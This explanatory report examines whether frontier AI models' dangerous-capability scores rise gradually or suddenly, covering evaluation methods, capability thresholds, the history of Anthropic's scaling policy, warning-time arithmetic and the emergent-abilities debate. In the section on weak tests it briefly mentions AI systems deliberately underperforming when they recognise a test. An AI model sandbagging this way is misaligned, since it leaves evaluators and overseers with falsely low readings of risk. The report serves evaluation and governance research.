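# Evidence that dangerous-capability scores rise gradually across model generations

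## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why their trends matter

A dangerous-capability test assesses whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, regardless of how the model tends to behave. AI developers and some government institutes run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The tests mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and long stretches of autonomous work, including AI research.

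Testers often give the same test to successive generations of frontier models. A model generation is a newly released frontier model compared with its predecessors, either from the same developer or across the frontier as a whole. Researchers and companies disagree about how scores on dangerous skills change between generations. Scores may rise gradually, in which case testers can see a worrying level approaching before any model reaches it, or a new model may have a skill that its predecessors lacked.

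The definition deliberately excludes a model's tendencies. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, separates capability from alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A disobedient model can be harmless, and a malicious user can do great damage with an obedient one. The primer also counts even an impressive skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, even if a model explains uranium enrichment perfectly well, its user still needs centrifuges. A score that means little for a novice can therefore matter a good deal for a state laboratory that already owns the equipment.

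### Who tests, and how

Developers test their own models, mostly near the end of development. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, also gets access to many models before launch (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). METR, a non-profit evaluator, focuses on how well models work autonomously and tests public models for skills that could speed up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these skills are also getting harder to measure.

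The cheapest kind of test is a question set, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions and the tester counts the correct answers. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry body Frontier Model Forum cites a question set about troubleshooting virology experiments, with medical professionals' scores for comparison. Question sets are quick to repeat, so they are well suited to tracking scores over a long series of tests. But high scores are only indirect evidence of potential for real harm, and question sets saturate, meaning that models eventually score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

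In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and must work through a series of steps on its own. It might have to repair a reported fault in a real software project, or break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Scores depend heavily on the tools and working time the tester allows, so a low score may be due to a poor set-up.

A cyber range is a larger test, in which the model attempts a complete multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems, and has to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research division.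 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is therefore far from proof that they could break into a well-defended company, but it does show a large difference between the two newer models and the older one.

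The remaining kind of test, the uplift study, measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Researchers give the model to one group and withhold it from another. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Writing a protocol and carrying one out are different skills, so either result alone would give the wrong idea of the risk. Such trials are also expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for every model, which leaves few data points for a trend.

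### Thresholds and what they trigger

A test score has consequences only if a developer or government has specified in advance what level of ability calls for stronger safeguards. That level is called a capability threshold. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and deploying a biological or chemical weapon. Most large developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks.

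*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the "if-then" logic should work. If a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, a matching level of protection must be in place. Protection can mean tighter security against theft of the model, filters and monitoring on its use, or positive evidence that the model is safe. A company that cannot provide the protection should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

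The frameworks are looser in practice. The same study scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Laws have begun to rely on these frameworks anyway. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework, and California's SB-53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Vague thresholds also complicate the study of trends, because a company's announcement that a model has crossed one is partly a judgement. A cautious company may make that announcement well before the scores alone would require it.

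Whether a threshold crossing came as a surprise depends on what people knew beforehand. A precursor is a measured result or written warning about an earlier model that pointed towards a later crossing. If a model solves a third of a set of attack tasks and its successor solves nearly all of them, the earlier result is a precursor. So is a developer's written statement that its next model might reach the threshold, even if no score had changed yet.

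### Why testing before release depends on the pace

A test before release measures a model's capabilities at one point in time, and developers can't test every model in detail. The Frontier Model Forum describes a staged process that begins with automated comparisons with earlier models, which take days. If the new model looks no more capable than one already judged acceptable, or only modestly better while still far from any threshold, testing can stop. Otherwise, testers check whether it has the skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to serious harm, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If it does, they may simulate large parts of an attack from end to end.

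This arrangement works only if scores rise modestly between tests. If a developer's models gain at most five points at a time on some scale, it can let a model come fairly close to the threshold before acting. If a single generation sometimes adds thirty points, the developer needs safeguards ready thirty points below the threshold. According to the Forum's report, many developers address this problem by specifying in advance a score gain or a period of time that triggers fuller testing, however distant the threshold seems.

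Testing models only at release may also be too late. Someone could steal a model during training, and a highly autonomous one could do damage inside the company that built it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Inc. Russia, reporting on a November 2026 letter from AISI's leaders to the British prime minister, adds that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A series that contains only public models will then lag the real frontier by an unknown amount.

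### The case for gradual warning, and the case against

Google DeepMind gives the most careful statement of the view that smooth trends provide enough warning, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most non-physical work.) The company assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. If that holds, safety teams can extrapolate from current models and prepare for the next abilities, instead of defending against arbitrarily powerful systems from the start.

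Several arguments support the assumption that capabilities improve gradually. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones, and the unsolved ones soon limit the gains from a breakthrough on any one of them. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first. Historical searches for sudden leaps in other technologies have found some, but not many. The harms that worry DeepMind most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably, so a model that jumps from failing at such plans to succeeding erratically would not yet cause those harms. The company can tolerate jumps that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump in one narrow skill should matter less because the model's other weaknesses will probably still limit what it can do.

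OpenAI reached a similar position through its release policy. In 2019 it initially withheld its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early March 2025, connects that decision with an older belief that AGI would arrive as a discontinuous moment. The company now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, and argues that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one in use. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the document tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His worry about the burden of proof is compatible with OpenAI's view that progress is continuous.

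The opposing view, that capabilities appear suddenly, predates the field's current methods. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that no machine mind would be really useful until it neared some critical size, and that the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that an AI's gains could compound, because a system that improves AI research improves its own successors. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", skills absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, though other researchers attribute the apparent jumps largely to how the tests are scored.

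This second camp can accept that the underlying skill improves smoothly. Safety depends on whether a model completes the harmful task, and that can change quickly even while the skill improves gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that people usually care about the all-or-nothing measure, and that researchers may find a smoother one only after a sudden jump has surprised them. It also concedes that an outsider might discover a technique that sharply improves a model already in public use, after safety testing has ended.

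Much of the disagreement is about whether a narrow skill is dangerous by itself. DeepMind's reply looks fairly strong in biology, because someone with a good answer still needs materials and laboratory technique to make a pathogen. It looks weaker for cyber attacks, which take place entirely on computers, so fewer other requirements can slow the attacker down.

### Three claims that people run together

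"Progress is gradual, so we will see it coming" contains at least three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Dangerous-capability scores rise gradually if neighbouring model generations differ little on the same test compared with the gap between a harmless score and a dangerous one. Only a series of results can show this, and the test must be neither far too hard for the early models nor trivial for the late ones. Zero Energy looks like a jump if it is counted only as solved or unsolved, but that count doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came.

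Another is that people can predict the rise, and showing this requires a forecast recorded before the result. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at the first attempt. A forecast can also fail when scores rise smoothly, if the rate of increase changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Progress at twice the earlier rate is still gradual in the ordinary sense, but it halves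 the time left before capabilities reach any given level.

The last claim is that the warning is long enough to act on. That depends on calendar time, and on how long it takes to build safeguards and persuade someone to use them. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), an essay giving its author's own views, points out that forecasters use "continuous" to mean on trend, which is not the same as slow. OpenAI's document predicts a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years, and foreseeing such a change does not make it manageable. An essay on OpenAI's website comes close to the same conclusion. It describes consistent returns to greater computing power, then calls for "extreme caution" because nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise.

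A sudden jump in scores may also lead to no harm if someone gave a written warning early enough for safeguards to be ready, and a developer that keeps a wide safety margin can manage without a forecast. DeepMind assumes that capabilities rise gradually relative to computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily relative to time. It expects that AI could speed up research so much that capabilities jump within a short time. It also expects AI to speed up safety work. DeepMind thinks capabilities research and safety work will accelerate at roughly similar rates in the near future, but finds the balance between them hard to predict after that.

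## How a rising score can give warning, and how much time it buys

A rising score can give warning if testers use a handful of results to estimate when it will reach the capability threshold. They plot the scores of successive models by date, fit a trend and extend it to the threshold. The developer needs its safeguards in place before the estimated date.

This can go wrong at any stage. Two or three points are too few to establish a trend, and a test may saturate before models reach the threshold. If the threshold isn't defined as a test score, somebody has to judge which score corresponds to it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for skill at AI research. But Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like. A developer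 in that position can see that scores are rising without knowing how close they are to the threshold.

### The warning-time formula

Suppose some measured quantity doubles every D months, and the threshold is k times its present value. After t months the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). It reaches the threshold when that factor equals k, which gives:

**warning time = D × log₂(k)**

The term log₂(k) is the number of doublings left. It is 1 if the threshold is twice the present value and 3 if it is eight times that value. The formula suits quantities with no ceiling, such as a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human would need) that the model completes at a stated success rate. Because a percentage score can't rise above 100, the formula doesn't suit it.

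Part of the warning time is gone before anyone can use it. A model may improve just after one test, and nobody will know until the next. The testers then have to analyse the results and get them to the people who decide, who in turn need time to have safeguards built. The warning is long enough only if:

**D × log₂(k) > gap between tests + reporting delay + time to build safeguards**

In an invented example, a developer tests its models every 3 months, takes 2 months to report the results and needs 6 months to build safeguards, for a total of 11 months. Its latest score is an eighth of the threshold, so the score must double three times to reach the threshold.

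| Invented case | Doubling time | Warning time | Time needed | Time left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | 4 months | 12 months | 11 months | 1 month |
| Slower progress | 8 months | 24 months | 11 months | 13 months |

Progress is only twice as fast in the faster case, but the time left over falls from 13 months to 1 because testing, reporting and building take as long as before. METR estimated a speed-up of about this size for Anthropic.

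If the true threshold is half the score the developer assumed, the warning shrinks by one doubling time, whether the assumed threshold was eight times the present score or eighty times. An error in the estimated doubling time adds up over every remaining doubling, so it changes the warning more when the threshold is far off.

Suppose the developer in the faster case trains a new model whose score jumps two doublings at once, from an eighth of the threshold to half of it. The one remaining doubling takes 4 months at the usual pace, but the safeguards take 6, so the developer is 2 months short even if it tests the model and reports the result on the first day. With a doubling time of 8 months, the same jump would leave 8 months, and the developer could still finish if testing and reporting took no more than 2 of them. A developer that runs short of time can delay its next model, though its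 competitors may not delay theirs.

### Safety margins

The usual remedy is a safety margin. The developer sets an alarm level below the threshold and starts preparing when a model reaches it, so that one large increase doesn't take a model past the threshold unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include such margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

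The margin depends on the same quantities as before. If scores double every 4 months, they grow by a factor of about 6.7 in the 11 months that the invented developer needs, so its alarm should go off at about 15% of the threshold. If they double every 8 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.6, and the alarm can go off as late as about 39% of the threshold.

These margins assume steady growth. To also allow for one model that arrives two doublings ahead of the trend, the developer has to divide the alarm level by four again. In the faster case, that puts the alarm level just under 4% of the threshold. The latest score in the example is already at 12.5%, so the developer should have started work 7 months ago.

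A developer that sets a low alarm level, such as 4% of the threshold, will spend money on safeguards, and perhaps restrict its products, long before its models are dangerous. Its staff and customers will have good reasons to ask for a higher level. Even a low level will not give warning in time if the score jumps by more than the margin allows for.

### How Anthropic's intervals and margin have changed

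Anthropic included both regular testing and a numerical margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a statement for that year's UK AI safety summit, Anthropic said it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy.

In the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train the same model without improvements in training methods, so it rises with better techniques as well as more chips. Anthropic also promised tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from better tools.

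Anthropic aimed to design its tests so that a model would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided the warning at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next, which would still leave a factor of 1.5 before the danger point. Training could continue within that remaining margin while the testers worked. The policy also allowed for more frequent tests at higher levels of risk, such as after every doubling of effective compute.

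Anthropic set a definite score as the trigger for one skill, autonomous self-replication. It would treat a model as showing early signs of this skill if the model achieved an overall success rate of 50% on a listed set of tasks.

The number of months that a margin in computing power gives a developer depends on how quickly the developer scales up. Anthropic dealt with this by promising to pause training if a model set off the alarm before the required security was ready. The company would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level of risk, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and consider deleting them. A developer that keeps such a promise needs much less warning, because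 it can pause for as long as the security work takes.

The three-month interval and the sixfold margin lasted 13 months. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because it had found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It kept the fourfold compute rule but replaced the numerical margin with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results. Anthropic also dropped the 50% trigger. It no longer thought that self-replication at that level required stronger safeguards, and instead made it a "checkpoint" for further testing.

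On the page where it logs these changes, Anthropic also admits some lapses in the policy's first year. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the scores may have been too low. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it said its methods couldn't predict margins with confidence.

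Anthropic judged the risk from the missing margin to be minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This reasoning is a little circular, since a margin is most useful when improvement stops being smooth. But a margin that nobody can measure gives little protection, so dropping the figure was probably better than keeping it.

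Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than setting a compute interval or numerical margin in its main text. The reports will cover Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it will publish an analysis of how that model changes the last report's assessment. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model poses significant extra risk. The company says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

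The rewrite also changed the promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

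That reasoning is plausible for the industry as a whole, but it makes warning time more important. Outside those two situations, Anthropic has not firmly committed to waiting if its safeguards take longer to build than the warning lasts. The rewrite includes a published roadmap of safety goals, which could help Anthropic build some safeguards early.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the reporting rules again. A Risk Report now describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If reports come out every six months, a model deployed just after one of these dates may not appear in a report for about seven months. If testing and reporting took 7 months in the invented example instead of 5, the 12-month warning would be a month too short. The delay mainly affects outsiders such as governments, because Anthropic's own staff see test results sooner. The rules on separate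 updates for significantly riskier models should shorten it in the most serious cases.

Anthropic at least publishes its changes with reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something about testing or lowered its standards.

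### How weak tests delay detection

The formula assumes that a test measures a model's true ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, drop that assumption and calculate how long testers might take to notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

The analysis places danger on a single scale and assumes that testers can rank their tests by the level of danger each one detects. It also assumes that there are no false alarms, so a test for a level above the model's true level never detects danger. A test for a lower level can miss the danger, and how often it succeeds depends on its sensitivity, which testers can raise by investing more in tests for that level. The testers' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

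From these assumptions, the probability that testers have noticed a crossing is:

**P = 1 − e^(−A)**

A is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level (formally, the integral of sensitivity over that range). Suppose sensitivity is 0.5 for every unit of danger. When models are one unit past the threshold, A is 0.5, and there is a 39% chance that testers have noticed. At five units past it, the chance is 92%. Even sensitive tests add nothing to A if they only cover levels below the threshold.

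In an example from Bova and colleagues, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. When the tests are equally good along the whole scale, testers notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. When the tests are a quarter as sensitive, testers take 1.5 steps to notice it and miss it altogether in just under 10% of cases.

The results get much worse if good testing stops at level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing is still only about 10% with the more sensitive tests, but it rises to 40% with the weaker ones. The average delay with the weaker tests falls slightly, to 1.27 steps, but that average leaves out the crossings that nobody notices. If the threshold is above the point where good testing stops, the chance of missing it is over 80% with either set of tests.

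Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed testing budget between tests near the current frontier, which track the trend, and harder tests above the threshold, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. If the whole budget went to tests above the threshold, testers would see very little of the climb towards it, and decision-makers might take the lack of bad news as a sign of safety and cut the budget further. Testing only near the frontier lets errors build up if old estimates were too low, because testers use those estimates to help decide where to aim new tests.

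Scores that are too low also make the formula overestimate the warning time. If the true score in the invented example is twice the measured one, the threshold is four times the present true score, not eight. The faster case then gives 8 months of warning instead of 12, which is less than the developer needs. If tests underestimate capability by a larger factor with each model generation, the developer will also overestimate the doubling time.

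Bova and colleagues think that competition could produce this pattern. In their simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the pressure to release models grows. The early estimates are accurate, which may persuade people that they understand the danger well, but a large error then appears just past the threshold. Starting late is also a problem, because testers have to build the same sensitivity in less time and with less information about how fast danger is rising. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in small steps if models are approaching a threshold and tests have tended to underestimate them. That would allow more time for testing and should also make a jump of two doublings less likely.

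The model has no term for the time needed to build safeguards, and it doesn't estimate harm. It also leaves out false alarms, which real tests produce, and it uses a single scale, although the most dangerous AI systems will probably combine several skills that don't fit on one. Bova and colleagues discuss AI systems that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, but the formula doesn't represent this directly.

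Nobody has measured the sensitivity of a real set of tests, which is the biggest gap. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and found it hard to work out sensitivity from either. The percentages are therefore illustrations and don't estimate any actual developer's chance of missing a crossing. The advice to keep building harder tests is better supported, because a test that only measures capability below the threshold can't show that a model has crossed it.

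## Why the same progress can look gradual or sudden

The warning-time formula applies only if testers can see a score rising. But on some tests the score stays near zero for several model generations and then climbs steeply. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such curves reflect real, sudden gains in ability or only how testers grade the answers.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

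As developers made language models larger, the models' average error at predicting text fell very regularly, but some skills didn't improve as regularly. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of adding long numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models answered more or less at random from 100 million parameters (the learned numbers in a model) until 13 billion, where performance jumped.

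Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and argued that nobody could predict these emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their main plots show performance against the computing power used in training, for five families of models on eight tasks. On one arithmetic test, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

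GPT-3's scores on a test of word meanings stayed flat as the models grew, and even the largest couldn't beat chance. Its developers suggested that the design might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. Wei and colleagues warned that risks, such as the ability to write harmful content, could emerge in the same way. They also found that performance depended on more than size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because of better training data.

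Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had probably created most of these jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size, and a five-token answer earns a point only when every token is right. The chance of a point is then roughly the chance for one token raised to the fifth power, which stays low for a long time and then climbs fast. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect, because a model can give the right option steadily more probability but earn no point until that option becomes the most likely.

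To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two arithmetic tasks to the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI. When they marked only exact answers as correct, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. When they marked the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also created an emergent ability on purpose by training small networks to reconstruct images. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

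An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that people could perhaps drop this worry about AI. The paper itself says only that earlier reports of emergence may well be a mirage, and that large models could still have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models' underlying predictions improved while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply to that, since multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. The smoother measure didn't show when the score would jump, which a developer would need to know to have warning.

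Some sudden jumps in scores remain even when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the exams using the probability each model gave the correct answer, and the turning point remained. Their 28 smaller models were all close to chance on these four datasets, so testing only those models would have given no sign of the later improvement.

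Past the turning point, though, Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually. The improvement started late, but a developer that tested often enough would see it begin. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measurements to address Schaeffer's criticism and also reports discontinuous behaviour, but its models were very small. None of these studies measured a dangerous skill. Together they make it likely that the scoring method explains many of the early jumps but not all of them.

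### A task with 32 steps

All-or-nothing scoring has a larger effect on longer tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as one of AISI's cyber ranges does, and counts as a success only if every step works. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the attack is p³². If the attack stops at the first failure, the average number of steps completed is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

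| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed before a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% makes half as many errors and gets more than twice as far, but it still almost never finishes the attack. An increase from 95% to 99% takes it from finishing about one attempt in five to nearly three in four. A developer that counts only finished attacks would see very little progress for a while and then a lot, whereas one that also counts completed steps would see fairly steady progress.

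The steps of a real attack aren't independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't either, but defend the assumption of independence as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves. A model will probably get most steps right if it has understood the network and fail at several if it hasn't. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of steps in half of its attempts and at 81% in the other half. Its average is still 90%, but it completes the attack 36% of the time instead of 3.4%. When failures cluster like this, the rate of full success starts to rise earlier and rises less abruptly.

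A model's chance of finishing a task also rises if it can detect a failed step and retry it once. If the retry has the same 90% chance of success, the success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps goes from 3.4% to 72.5%. Better tools around the model could produce this gain without any new skill in the model itself.

Unequal steps can make the curve steeper. A model might be 99% reliable at 31 of the steps but succeed at the remaining one only 5% of the time. It would then finish less than 4% of its attempts. A successor that manages that one step 95% of the time would finish about 70%, even though the average success rate per step would have risen only from 96% to 99%. Testers who recorded where each attempt failed would know that one step caused most of the failures. That is a useful early sign, but it doesn't tell them when a model will succeed at that step.

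### When harm needs every step

When harm requires completing every step, the steep curve on an all-or-nothing measure describes the danger correctly, because an attacker who gets stuck after 28 steps may have stolen nothing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues never ruled out such measures. They argued that abilities that look unpredictable on an all-or-nothing measure can become more predictable on a continuous one.

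A developer therefore has reason to record both finished attacks, which better indicate what the current model could do, and completed steps, which better indicate what the next one might do. A low rate of finished attacks is a poor measure of how far away the danger is. In the 32-step example, a model that finishes 3.4% of its attempts needs to halve its per-step error rate only twice to finish 44%.

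Serious harm may also start well before a model succeeds reliably. If attempts are independent and failures don't prevent further attempts, a model with a 3.4% success rate has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Many computer attacks are easy to repeat, although defenders may notice the failures. Someone trying to grow a pathogen loses materials and weeks of work with each failure. A skilled person can also take over the steps that the model can't do, so a model that never completes an attack alone could still help someone complete one.

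### Floors, small samples and saturation

On a long task, weak models all score zero. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish the 32-step attack about once in 1,260 attempts, so a tester who made ten attempts would almost certainly record zero successes. A successor that succeeds at each step 90% of the time makes half as many errors, but it would still score zero in about seven out of ten such tests. Multiple-choice tests have a similar floor at the level of guessing, which is 25% with four options.

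Zero successes in 10 runs is weak evidence that a model can't do something. The true success rate could be as high as about 26%, because even at that rate ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. If the next model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, the two models may still be equally good despite the apparent jump. If three successes fell at random among the 20 runs, all three would land in the second model's ten about 11% of the time. With 100 runs per model, zero successes would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%, and a rise from zero to 30 successes would be strong evidence of real improvement.

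Schaeffer and colleagues saw this in their arithmetic experiment. When they generated more test questions, all the GPT-3 models scored above chance, including small ones that had seemed to have no ability. The four models were also very unevenly spaced in size. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a gap that wide can make steady improvement look sudden.

Anyone who searches enough results will also find a few jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that some researchers claimed emergence because they hadn't allowed for these chance jumps.

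A saturated test of basic skills can also hide the improvement that makes a long attack dependable. A model that succeeds in 10 runs out of 10 could have a true success rate as low as 74%. On a 100-question test, a model that is 99% reliable and one that is 99.9% reliable will often get the same score or differ by a single point, but the first would finish the 32-step attack 72.5% of the time and the second 97%.

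When models saturate a test, testers usually write a harder one. If it is much harder, current models will score near zero on it, and it may distinguish between later models for only a generation or two before it saturates too. On a chart of such tests, steady progress can look like a series of stalls and leaps. The sudden change on AISI's Zero Energy range could be an example, although the success counts alone can't rule out a real leap in capability.

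### How averages smooth a series

Averaging over many tasks usually produces a smoother line. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each of which flips from failure to reliable success at a different level of skill. If every new model masters six more tasks, the average rises in a straight line, by six points each time, even though the score on each task jumps. In a 2022 passage that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Deep Ganguli and colleagues observed this pattern in language models, writing that performance is predictable at a general level but that performance on a specific task can emerge abruptly.

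From the average, a developer can reasonably expect the next model to pass about six more tasks, but can't tell which ones. That is a serious limitation if only two or three of the hundred tasks would be dangerous. Composite scores have the same weakness, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks. A smooth rise in such an index is decent evidence that general ability is rising steadily, but much weaker evidence about any one skill.

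An average can jump too, if many of its tasks depend on the same missing ability. MMLU combines 57 subjects, yet Wei and colleagues found that its average stayed at the level of guessing and then rose. Du and colleagues were surprised that the four datasets on which improvement started late all began to improve at about the same loss, even though they covered two languages and different kinds of answers. They suspected that the four were similarly difficult. If harder tasks tend to become possible together, a developer can't rely on dangerous skills arriving one at a time.

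### Whether any scale has equal units

A more radical argument is that no existing scale of AI capability can show how large an improvement is, even if unlimited test runs solved the problem of small samples, because none has units of equal size. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 21. On an exam, the step from 40% to 50% may take much more or much less learning than the step from 50% to 60%, depending on the questions. Exam scores can rank candidates, but they can't show whether someone's progress is steady, accelerating or sudden. If this argument is right, the same is true of test scores for AI models.

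More elaborate scales don't remove the difficulty. Chess ratings have equal units of a kind, since a lead of 400 points always means ten-to-one odds. Testers can rate models in the same way, by how often one beats another on a set of questions, but those odds measure skill only on those questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index converts test scores into capability with a standard S-shaped curve. For a typical test, that curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the data just as well and give different gaps in capability. Test-writers also aim new tests at whatever is difficult for current models, so a bend in the index can come from the tests instead of the models.

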